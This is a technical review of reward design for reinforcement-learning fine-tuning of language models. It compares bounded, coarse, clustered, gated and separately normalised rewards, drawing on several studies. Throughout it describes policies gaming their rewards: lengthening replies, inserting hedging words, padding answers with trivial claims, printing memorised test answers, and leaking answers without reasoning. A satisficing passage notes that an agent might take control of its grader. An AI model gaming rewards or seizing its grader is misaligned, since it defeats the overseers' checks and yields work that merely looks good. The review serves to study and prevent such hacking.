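Bounding the scores was not enough on its own. Clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running average, much as CUDA-L1 does at 1.5, gave a win rate of 0%. This is probably because the running average rises with the model's scores, which raises the cap and lets higher scores keep earning more reward. A fixed ceiling on the score and a stronger KL penalty both reduced hacking. The position of the S-curve also mattered. When the researchers moved its steep part to three points above the reference answer, the model learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward.

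Bounding the top of the reward helps because a reward model is least reliable at extreme scores. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's preference probabilities with the judge's verdicts. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, above which a higher probability was a much weaker sign of a better answer. A reward model learns from comparisons between ordinary answers, so it has little basis for scoring very unusual ones, and an optimiser that maximises its score will tend to find the answers it overrates most. On the S-curve, 0.8 corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference answer. Increasing that lead to 10 points adds only 0.2 to the reward, compared with 8.6 if the reward is the raw score. A hack that reaches the top of the curve still gets nearly full marks, but the curve removes most of the incentive to look for a more extreme one.

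Fu and colleagues found that the method did little to raise the best win rate a model reached during training. The main benefit was that the win rate stayed high for longer, which makes it easier to stop training before hacking sets in. Most of the evaluation relied on language models as judges, but two of the researchers also compared 200 pairs of answers by hand and preferred the trained model's answers about as often as the judge did.

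The effect was also smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit under PPO to the reward-predicting network, which learns more steadily when rewards are bounded, and GRPO has no such network. GRPO's normalisation of rewards within each group probably also contributes. Answers that lead the reference by four and five points score 0.982 and 0.993 on the S-curve, but a group split evenly between them gets advantages of −1 and +1, the same as with raw scores. With Llama 3.1-8B under GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on raw scores, and Preference as Reward ended at only 62%. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no lasting hacking with either reward, and the raw score finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%.

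## The case for coarse rewards

A graded score helps training only if its finer distinctions reflect real differences in quality. If a grader gives 84 to one summary and 79 to another that is just as good, GRPO reinforces the first more than the second, and whatever earned the extra five points becomes more common. A pass/fail reward with a threshold of 70 gives both summaries the same reward. Some researchers therefore argue for coarse rewards even when a smooth score is available.

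### Different scores for equally good answers

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. One of its examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several right answers because the tournament awards several titles. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

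Viswanathan and colleagues call this fault oversensitivity. They assume that the possible answers to a prompt fall into a limited number of classes, and that all answers in a class are equally good. Write *u* for an answer's class, *r* for its score, and ε for the largest gap in scores that still counts as a tie. Two probabilities then describe a reward model:

$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

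$$S(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

*D* is discriminative ability, the chance that the better of two answers gets a clearly higher score. *S* is specificity, the chance that two equally good answers get about the same score. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1's discriminative ability on the Wimbledon answers is 83% and its specificity is 25%.

Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure discriminative ability, because they usually compare a good answer with worse ones. The best models reach 94% on one such benchmark, RewardBench, and 84% on its successor. But a reward model can rank every good answer above every bad one and still have a specificity of zero. To show this, Viswanathan and colleagues write the score as

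$$r = s\,u + d + \eta$$

where *s* is the gap between neighbouring classes, *d* is a constant, and η is a bonus or deduction for features that have nothing to do with quality. If η is always smaller than *s*/2 in size, it can never lift a worse answer above a better one.

Suppose summaries are either acceptable or unacceptable. Acceptable ones score 80 on average and unacceptable ones 60, and style moves each score by up to 10 points either way, with every amount equally likely. All the acceptable summaries then score above 70 and all the unacceptable ones below it. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average is 70 and the standard deviation is about 11.5. An acceptable summary gets an advantage of about +1.7 if it is in the style the grader overrates most, but about 0 if it is in the style the grader underrates most. An unacceptable summary in the most overrated style also gets about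 0. A pass/fail reward with a threshold of 70 gives every acceptable summary an advantage of +1 and every unacceptable one −1.

The problem grows as training succeeds. When half the summaries are acceptable, style accounts for 25% of the variance in their scores. That share rises to 48% when 90% are acceptable and to 89% when 99% are. Once all the summaries are acceptable, GRPO can reinforce only style.

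The theory treats η as noise, but η is a fixed property of each answer, so a policy can learn to raise it. It therefore differs from the random grader error that gives an optimiser a reason to aim above the pass mark.

In this simple setting, a cut halfway between the two classes gives perfect discrimination and perfect specificity. For the raw score, the average of the two measures never exceeds 83%, whatever the tolerance. The result is weaker if style effects follow a bell curve, because some answers then land on the wrong side of the cut. If the gap between classes is twice the standard deviation of the style effect, the cut puts the better answer above the worse one 71% of the time, compared with 92% for the raw score with no tolerance. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the cut still improves the average of discrimination and specificity, but a designer who cares more about discrimination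 might prefer the raw score.

### Grouping scores into levels

In practice nobody knows where the classes begin and end. The paper's method, reward clustering, estimates this afresh for each group of answers.

The method first measures how uncertain the reward model is about each answer. It scores the answer four times with dropout, which randomly switches off a small part of the network (here 2%), and takes the standard deviation of the four scores. For each pair of answers, it then estimates the probability that their rewards lie within a chosen distance Δ of each other:

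$$P(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here μ is an answer's estimated reward, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Answers can share a cluster only if this probability exceeds a set minimum for every pair in it. The method then ranks the clusters by average score and uses the ranks as rewards, so all answers in a cluster get the same reward.

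For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and the minimum probability is 0.8. Suppose three answers score 0, 4 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 3. Two answers 4 points apart have a 92% chance of lying within 10 points of each other, so they can share a cluster. The answers at 0 and 8 have only a 68% chance, so they can't. Clustering removes most small distinctions, but here the middle answer has to join one neighbour and get a different reward from the other, although it is equally close to both.

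Ranks also discard the size of the gaps. An answer that scores 1,000 points above everything else earns only one step more than the next cluster. (If the other answers all share one cluster, GRPO's normalisation still gives the outlier the largest possible advantage.)

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on the part of RewardBench 2 that has several right answers per prompt. They treated all right answers as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread in scores. They also tried a simpler reward that splits each prompt's answers at the median score.

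| Reward model | Discrimination, raw | Discrimination, median split | Discrimination, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, median split | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 67.6 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 60.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 67.3 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 66.5 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 59.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 58.7 | 56.0 |

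The trade was best for GRM, whose specificity rose by 37 points while its discrimination fell by 14. The two Skywork models lost about 2 points of discrimination and gained 5 to 10 points of specificity.

The median split discriminated poorly with every reward model because it always puts half the answers on each side, however many are good. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and the reward model ranks all four at the top. The upper half then contains four right answers and four wrong ones, all with the same reward. Each right answer beats only 8 of the 12 wrong ones, so discrimination is 67% even though the ranking was perfect. These results support using a few well-placed levels, but not cutting a score at an arbitrary point.

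Clustering looks more harmful on a stricter measure, the share of prompts on which every right answer outscores every wrong one. This share fell from 83% to 35% for GRM and from 99% to 75% for Skywork V1. A prompt fails if even one wrong answer is in the same cluster as a right one.

### Training on levels

A better benchmark score doesn't guarantee better training, so Viswanathan and colleagues also planted a flaw in a reward model and tested whether a policy exploited it. They trained the reward model on pairs of answers to prompts with precise instructions. In most pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, the answers were equally correct, but one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe" and was labeled as better. These hedged pairs made up 10% of the data in one version and 20% in another.

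In the 20% version, training on the raw reward improved the policy's accuracy at first, but then the policy filled its answers with hedging words and became less accurate. It first answered one riddle with "casino", but eventually wrote "possibly" in almost every clause of its answer. With clustered rewards, the policy hedged a little more than before but stayed accurate, and its answer to the riddle stopped changing. The raw reward did less damage in the 10% version. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well there but badly in the 20% version, which suggests that the damage came from many ordinary distinctions in style rather than a few very high scores.

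The experiment may resemble the theory too closely. The researchers knew that hedging was irrelevant to quality, and they designed the data so that correctness dominated. With a real reward model, a small difference in score may come from style or from something that readers value.

They therefore also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with the four existing reward models. Testing each reward model on three benchmarks with two strengths of KL penalty gave 24 comparisons, each based on three runs per reward. Clustered rewards were better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The clearest gains were on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Llama scored 77.5 on it before training.

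| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Clustered, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Clustered, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Skywork V2 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| GRM | 43.5 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 69.1 |
| ArmoRM | 53.0 | 77.8 | 60.0 | 80.0 |

Much of the benefit of clustering came from limiting the damage done by training. With GRM and the weaker KL penalty, the final score was nearly 20 points higher with clustered rewards than with raw ones, but still well below the starting model's. Across all 24 comparisons, the average score finished above the starting model's 13 times with clustered rewards and 10 times with raw ones. For Skywork V1, strengthening the KL penalty protected IFEval scores far better than clustering did, but for ArmoRM, clustering protected them better.

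"None significantly worse" is also a weak claim with three runs per condition. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Skywork V2 with the stronger penalty scored 51.6 with raw rewards and 33.4 with clustered ones. One clustered run failed badly, which raised the standard deviation to 28.3, so the drop did not count as significant. The researchers attribute the bad run to a problem that also occurred with raw rewards, in which the model answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. All the training used GRPO and the same starting model. The researchers acknowledge that coarser rewards may slow learning and lower a model's peak ability.

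### Empathy, facts and code

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide a second comparison in *Echo-N1*, a report on a model trained for emotionally supportive conversation. They adapted a reward model called WorldPM, which picked the better of two replies 98% of the time on their test set. But WorldPM overrated long replies, so in training the policy soon began writing longer and longer ones, until it hit the length limit.

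Scoring each reply by its probability of beating a reference reply, as Fu and colleagues did with their S-curve, delayed the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Zhang and colleagues compared this probability with a pass/fail version, which scores only whether the reply wins. The pass/fail version performed better and delayed the hacking. They suggest that it matches how people judge, since people can say which of two replies is better but rarely by how much. The evidence consists of training curves, and the pass/fail version only delayed the hacking.

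Pass/fail rewards did not always prevent reward hacking for Zhang and colleagues. Another of their graders gave 1 if a reply sounded human and 0 if it sounded like a machine. One version received only the reply, without the preceding conversation, and classified 91% of test replies correctly. They report that training on it led to severe reward hacking, with natural-sounding replies that ignored logical consistency. Reducing a grader's output to 0 or 1 doesn't help when the grader can't detect a fault, because it still passes answers that have that fault.

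For factual accuracy, a natural graded score is the share of an answer's claims that a search can confirm. A model can raise this share by padding the answer. An answer with ten claims, two of them false, scores 80%. If the model adds ten obvious truths, the score rises to 90%, even though both false claims are still there.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give no partial credit, for this kind of reason. Their method retrieves passages from web pages and has another language model check the whole answer for contradictions with them. The reward is 1 if that model finds none and 0 otherwise, so the padded answer still gets 0.

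They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward and with the graded one. In long answers, the share of false claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8% with the pass/fail reward and to 51.7% with the graded reward. The graded reward also had a larger side effect, lowering the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the pass/fail reward. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the pass/fail reward again reduced false claims more, by 43% compared with 29% for the graded reward.

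All-or-nothing scoring also favors answers that make fewer claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36%. An answer with no claims earns full marks because it contradicts nothing. Chen and colleagues rely on a KL penalty to keep answers informative, and report that the number of correct claims in long answers hardly changed.

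The two rewards in this comparison differed in checking method as well as coarseness. The graded reward checked extracted claims one by one against shorter passages, while the pass/fail reward checked the whole answer at once, so some of the benefit may come from the checking method. A cleaner test would use the same method to compute the share of confirmed claims for both models, then train one on the share itself and the other on whether it equals 100%.

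The same issue arises with programs, since a designer could give partial credit for the share of tests passed. DeepCoder (2025), an open 14-billion-parameter coding model from Agentica and Together AI, earned a reward only if its program passed every sampled test. Its developers gave no partial credit because it could teach a model to print the known answers to public tests or to settle for passing the easy ones.

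GRPO makes this danger worse. Suppose 15 of 16 programs fail every test and the other passes 3 of 15 tests by printing memorised answers. With partial credit it earns only 0.2, but normalisation gives it an advantage of 3.87, the same as a complete solution would have received in its place. With all-or-nothing scoring, the whole group earns 0 and training reinforces nothing. However, a program that legitimately solves a fifth of the problem also earns 0, which smooth scores are meant to prevent.

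The factuality reward and DeepCoder both put the pass mark at the top of the scale, so outputs can't cluster just above it. Both give every failure the same score. They are good evidence against partial credit that a model can easily earn, but they don't show that a designer should ignore the difference between a summary that scores 71 and one that scores 95.

### Goals that are only "good enough"

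An older argument for stopping at a threshold comes from decision theory. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The hope is that giving a machine a goal with a ceiling removes the reason for extreme behaviour. For example, a machine built to make a million paperclips can stop when it reaches that number, whereas it could always use more steel if its goal were to make as many as possible.

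The exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty partly supports this hope. Suppose a flaw in the grader lets a rare summary score 500 on a scale meant to end at 100. If the reward is *s*/100 and β is 0.125, training multiplies the probability of that summary relative to one scoring 70 by nearly 10¹⁵. Under a threshold reward that both summaries pass, their relative probability doesn't change, though the faulty summary is still rewarded.

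Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that putting a ceiling on a machine's goal does not limit the resources it might spend pursuing it. A machine with the goal of making at least a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had made them, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. If it chooses actions by their probability of success, it gains a little from counting again or building more equipment to check.

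The same reasoning applies to a noisy pass mark, where an optimiser gains by aiming higher because that makes it more likely to pass. This is usually good in the summariser's case, because the way to improve its chances is to write a better summary. But for a system that can act on its surroundings, the most reliable way to pass might be to take control of the grader.

One reply is to cap the probability as well, so that any plan with at least a 95% chance of success is acceptable. Stuart Armstrong's post "Satisficers want to become maximisers" (2011) explains that this rule still allows extreme plans. For example, the agent could turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser would easily meet the standard.

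Both objections concern agents that plan, and both depend on what else the goal contains. Raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.9% is worth only 0.009 of a pass, so even a slight penalty for effort outweighs the gain from extra precautions. An uncapped score doesn't limit effort in this way, because a large enough increase can outweigh any fixed penalty. Armstrong's objection matches the finding that, without any penalties, every policy that always passes is equally good. A KL penalty can favour modest passes if the reference model mostly produces those, but the threshold alone does not.

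### Whether higher scores mean better work

The choice between smooth and coarse scores depends on whether differences in score above the pass mark track differences in true quality in practice. If a summary that scores 90 is usually better than one that scores 75, a reward that treats them alike discards information and lets the model's summaries settle near the pass mark. But if the extra 15 points come from style, rewarding them trains the model to write in that style.

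Whether a higher score means better work depends on the grader and the part of the scale. A kernel that runs twice as fast is more useful than one that runs 1.2 times as fast, provided the timer is reliable. The reward model that Fu and colleagues tested was a much weaker guide near the top of its scale, which supports using a graded reward that levels off there.

A designer can check this before choosing a reward. From summaries that score at least 70, the designer can form pairs whose scores differ by a fixed amount, such as 75 and 85, and ask people which summary in each pair is better without showing them the scores. The summaries in a pair should be of similar length, so that a preference for long answers shared by the scorer and the readers isn't mistaken for agreement about quality. If people choose the higher-scoring summary about half the time, the score difference doesn't match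 their preferences. If they actually prefer the higher-scoring summary 60% of the time, a test with 200 pairs would detect that preference about four times in five.

The check has to continue during training, because a score that tracks quality on the untrained model's summaries may stop tracking it once the policy has learned how to raise the score. If agreement starts at 70% and falls to 50%, that would be a sign to flatten the reward above the mark from then on.

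Training separate copies of the model would test the effect directly. All copies would use the same grader and get no reward for scores below 70. Above 70, one copy would get a flat reward, another a reward that rises with the score, and a third a reward with a few levels found by clustering. A fourth would get the rising reward with the scores shuffled at random among the passing summaries in each group, which keeps the spread of rewards but breaks their link to the summaries. People would then grade summaries from each copy. If the rising reward beat both the flat and the shuffled ones, the finer distinctions would be worth rewarding. If it did worse than the shuffled one, those distinctions would be misleading the model, which can learn a consistent preference for style but can't learn anything from random differences.

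## Combining accuracy, format and conciseness

A designer who doesn't trust one grader to rank answers above the pass mark can add other scores, such as format, conciseness or the model's stated confidence. These could separate answers that all pass, so that a right answer in 200 words scores higher than one in 2,000. They could also make hacking harder, because a trick that works on one check may not work on the others.

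### When several checks beat one

Suppose three checks test whether an answer is right, and each passes 20% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of wrong answers pass all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one trick causes all their errors, 20% still pass. More realistically, suppose 5% of wrong answers use a trick that fools all three checks, and the checks err independently on the rest, just often enough that each still passes 20% of wrong answers overall. The table assumes that 10% of the model's answers are right and that right answers always pass.

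| Checks | Wrong answers that pass | Wrong answers as a share of all passes |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 64% |
| Three checks, independent errors | 0.8% | 7% |
| Three checks, shared trick in 5% of wrong answers | 5.4% | 33% |
| Three checks, one trick fools all | 20% | 64% |

In the intermediate case, 93% of the false passes use the shared trick. Training reinforces whatever passes all three checks, so the trick becomes more common along with the right answers. Testing for independence on the untrained model therefore overstates how independent the checks will be during training. Requiring three passes also rejects more right answers. If each check independently fails 10% of them, 27% fail at least one.

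Of accuracy, format and conciseness, only accuracy tests whether the answer is right. A wrong answer can be perfectly formatted and very short. A stock phrase that wrongly passes the accuracy check will usually pass the other two as well, so adding them does little to stop it from being rewarded.

An ensemble of reward models is closer to three checks on the same quality. The designer trains several models on human preferences and uses their average or lowest score as the reward. Suppose three models give a trick answer 95, 70 and 60, and each gives an honest answer 73. The trick answer scores higher on the average, 75 to 73, but lower on the minimum, 60 to 73. If all three models overrate the trick answer, neither rule helps, and models that learned from the same human comparisons probably share many of their errors. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*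 (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 paper in which Eisenstein and colleagues found, in the words of its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### What a weighted sum pays for

The simplest way to combine scores is to add them. DeepSeek did this in the rule-based part of R1's training, where the reward was the sum of an accuracy score for a right answer and a format score for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The format score interferes little with accuracy, because a model can learn to use tags without getting worse at maths, and once every answer in a group uses them, the format score no longer affects the advantages.

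Conciseness is riskier because shorter reasoning may produce fewer right answers. Suppose the reward is

$$R = 0.6\,a + 0.2\,f + 0.2\,c$$

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *f* is 1 for the correct format, and *c* measures conciseness from 0 to 1. Careful answers are right 50% of the time, always follow the format and have a conciseness of 0.5, so they earn 0.60 on average. Hasty answers are right only 40% of the time but have full marks for format and conciseness, so they earn 0.64. Training on accuracy alone would favour the careful answers, but training on the weighted sum favours the hasty ones.

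Under these weights, raising conciseness from 0.5 to 1 adds as much reward as 17 more right answers per hundred, so hasty answers score higher whenever they are right more than a third of the time. Short, well-formatted answers earn 0.40 even if they are always wrong. This reward is right if the designer would accept that trade between conciseness and accuracy. But if conciseness was meant only to break ties between right answers, the combined score rewards a hack that accuracy alone would not.

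Smaller weights on format and conciseness help in this comparison. With weights of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.05 for each of the others, careful answers score 0.525 and hasty ones 0.46. But GRPO's normalisation removes this benefit whenever every answer in a group has the same accuracy score. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, and only one is hasty. That answer gets an advantage of +3.87 whether the weight on conciseness is 0.2 or 0.001. The model would learn nothing from this group if accuracy were the only reward, but the weighted sum trains it to be brief on questions it can't yet answer.

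### Penalties for known hacks

The extra terms can also be penalties. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two models of 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice medical questions. The models had to put their reasoning in one marked section and their answer in another. The penalties targeted two hacks: stating the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and writing the reasoning outside its section. The reward was

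$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{leak}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in an incorrect format. A language model measures how similar the reasoning is to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it becomes the penalty $P_{\text{leak}}$. $P_{\text{structure}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

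These penalties are strong because they apply to both right and wrong answers. A model that always skipped its reasoning, with a similarity of 0.8, would lose 0.4 on every answer, which would cancel the reward from being right 40% of the time.

| Model and test questions | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties | Hacking rate without penalties | Hacking rate with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
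| Qwen2.5-3B, same exam | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other health questions | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same exam | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, other health questions | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The penalties worked well for Qwen but not for Llama, which hacked more and answered less accurately on the unfamiliar questions. Each test set had only 200 questions. Bin Tarek and Beheshti also counted hacks with the same similarity measure and word limit that set the penalties, so a model that had only learned to reword its leaks would be counted as no longer hacking. In a survey, 15 people preferred the penalised Llama model's answers to those of Llama before any fine-tuning, so the survey doesn't show whether the penalties made the difference.

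### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

Verma describes a clearer failure of a weighted sum, in a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Rewarding accuracy alone hadn't taught the model to search well, so Verma made the reward a sum of five terms. The main one was F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. A "grounding" bonus depended on how much of the answer's wording appeared in the retrieved passages. The other three terms penalized the number of searches, near-duplicate searches and malformed search commands.

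At step 500 of training, the model matched the correct answer exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding was around 88%, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. It was making only about one search per question. The run collapsed at step 1,302, with outputs that hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

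Verma concludes that the problem was adding the reward terms together, because the model could get reward from the four behavioural terms without answering correctly. An answer that copies wording from whatever a single search returns would do well on all four. Changing the weights would change which mix of behaviours gets the most reward, but a wrong answer could still get some.

### Paying the extras only for right answers

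A gate pays the extra scores only when the answer is right. In the earlier example, the reward becomes

$$R = a\,(0.6 + 0.2\,f + 0.2\,c)$$

| Answers | Share right | Conciseness | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Hasty | 40% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Hasty, slightly more accurate | 46% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Short and always wrong | 0% | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

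Careful answers now score higher than hasty ones, and short wrong answers earn nothing. But hasty answers would score higher again if they were right 46% of the time, even though they would still be less accurate than careful ones. The gate has reduced how much accuracy the model can give up for conciseness without lowering its score, from 17 percentage points to 5.

We can put a limit on that loss. Let *e* be the total weight of the extras, which is 0.4 here, and let *p*\* be the accuracy of the most accurate policy. That policy earns at least (1 − *e*)*p*\* under the gate, while a policy with accuracy *p* earns at most *p*. The policy with the highest reward must therefore satisfy

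$$p \ge (1-e)\,p^*$$

With *e* = 0.4, the gate keeps at least 60% of the best possible accuracy, and with *e* = 0.05, at least 95%. For the weighted sum, the same argument gives only *p* ≥ *p*\* − *e*/(1 − *e*). Gates therefore matter most on hard questions. If the best policy answers a question correctly 4% of the time, accuracy can fall to zero under the weighted sum even with *e* = 0.05, whereas the gate keeps it at 3.8% or higher.

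These limits apply to average reward, and GRPO's normalisation weakens them. If all the answers in a group are correct, a shorter one still gets a full-sized advantage, however small the weight on conciseness. The designer wanted this ranking among correct answers, but a model that learns to be brief on easy questions may become less accurate on hard ones.

Verma repaired the search agent with a gate that opens gradually:

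$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \times \text{extras}$$

where σ is the logistic function and "extras" is the grounding bonus minus the three penalties. The multiplier is 0 when no words match, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma argues that a gradual gate keeps the reward differentiable, which GRPO doesn't need. The practical benefit is that partly right answers earn part of the extras.

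Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking. In later comparisons, a run on F1 alone made many pointless searches and collapsed within about 600 steps. A run with the extras but no gate didn't collapse, though it did worse than the gated one. This suggests that the extras were useful and that the gate made them safer. The measurements are uncertain, however, because two evaluations of the same gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't established why. That gap is larger than the original fall from 26.8% to 19.9%, so the fall is convincing only if Verma measured both points the same way.

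Verma's gate also covers the penalties, so an answer with no matching words isn't penalized for twenty wasted searches. Bin Tarek and Beheshti's penalties avoid this by applying to every answer. But penalties outside the gate bring back the problem with hard questions. If every answer in a group is wrong, the one with the fewest searches gets the highest advantage, and the model learns to search less on questions where it may need to search more.

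A gate also makes it hard for a model that rarely answers correctly to earn the extra rewards, so it may never learn the format that the checker needs to find its answer. Verma suggests first training such a model on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions. DeepSeek avoids this problem for format by rewarding it separately, so a correctly formatted wrong answer still earns that reward.

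### Normalising each score separately

Adding scores before GRPO normalises them can hide how well an answer did. For example, a group might contain two answers, each with a pass/fail score for correctness and another for format. If one answer fails both checks, its advantage is −1 and the other's is +1, whether the other passes one check or both.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each score within the group before adding the results. An answer then gets +2 for passing both checks and +1 for passing only one. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of scores.

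Normalising each score separately doesn't break every tie. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one check and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The totals are equal, so GRPO gets no training signal. They write that their method would still provide one, but after normalisation the first two answers each get +0.71 and −0.71, and the third gets −1.41 and +1.41. These values cancel unless the two checks have different weights.

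The method can also make a minor score dominate, so that a rare formatting mistake counts for more than a wrong answer. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are right, and all but one of the 16 follow the format. If the one that doesn't is a right answer, it gets +1 for correctness and −3.87 for format, a total of −2.87 before the final rescaling. A wrong answer in the correct format gets −0.74. Under ordinary GRPO with equal weights, both would get −0.88.

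Liu and colleagues' results mostly favour separate normalisation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, five times with each method. Average accuracy was 32.8% with separate normalisation and 30.2% with GRPO. The format was correct in 80.7% of outputs with separate normalisation and 76.3% with GRPO.

They also tested whether weights or gates protect accuracy better. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model received one reward for a right maths answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. A gate that gave the length reward only for right answers changed the results much more. The table shows results on AIME 2024.

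| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Separate normalisation, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without a gate, both methods made the answers much shorter and the model less accurate. The gate recovered 3 to 5 points of accuracy but let more answers run long, which is a sensible trade when accuracy matters most. Only the gate combined with separate normalisation beat the starting model. Each figure averages 16 attempts per problem, but with 30 problems a difference of a few points could still be due to chance. On MATH, an easier test, the gate changed accuracy by less than one point.

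Adding a score can also improve the main one. Liu and colleagues trained the same model to write programs and added a reward for code that runs without errors. With GRPO, the share of programs with errors on one set of coding problems fell from 14.1% to 3.9%, and the share of tests passed rose from 63.2% to 65.6%. A program has to run before it can pass a test, so these two rewards don't conflict the way accuracy and conciseness can.

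Verma also tried normalising the search agent's five scores separately, using a method called GDPO that is different from NVIDIA's method of the same name. None of the four versions beat the gated sum. Verma attributes this to correlation between the scores. A model that searches more finds better support for its answer but receives larger search penalties, so the separate advantages partly cancel. In the example with opposite scores, they cancel completely.

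The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Two of the four runs have no recorded best result, one ran out of memory at about step 213 and one stopped at around step 250. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) also describes a search agent trained with NVIDIA's method, but its use there doesn't show that the method works better than a gated sum. Whether separate normalisation suits search agents remains open.

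### Ranking answers without letting wrong ones win

A gate scores all wrong answers zero, so the model still learns nothing from a question it never answers correctly. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) rank wrong answers as well as right ones, but keep every wrong answer below the right ones. Their method, HERO, uses a program to check maths answers and a reward model to rank answers that the program gives the same mark.

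The two graders make different mistakes. Tao and colleagues tested them on 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard to check automatically. The best program accepted 68% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model with a pass mark of 1 accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. Adding a margin by raising the pass mark to 7 reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 18%. However, it then accepted only 62% of the right ones, so it was still less reliable than the program.

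HERO first sorts the answers in a group by whether the program passes them. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes *t* = 0 and the highest becomes *t* = 1. The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha t & \text{if the program fails the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta t & \text{if the program passes it} \end{cases}$$

With α and β both set to 0.05, failed answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and passed answers score between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can reorder answers within each range but can't rank a failed answer above a passed one.

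Tao and colleagues compared this with simpler rewards, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,000 problems with easily checked answers:

| Reward | Accuracy on easily checked problems | Accuracy on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Best weighted sum of the two | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The best of three weighted sums barely improved on the program alone. HERO did much better with the same two graders, especially on the 250 hard-to-check problems, where GPT-4o judged the answers. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely, but it kept most of its gain without this weighting.

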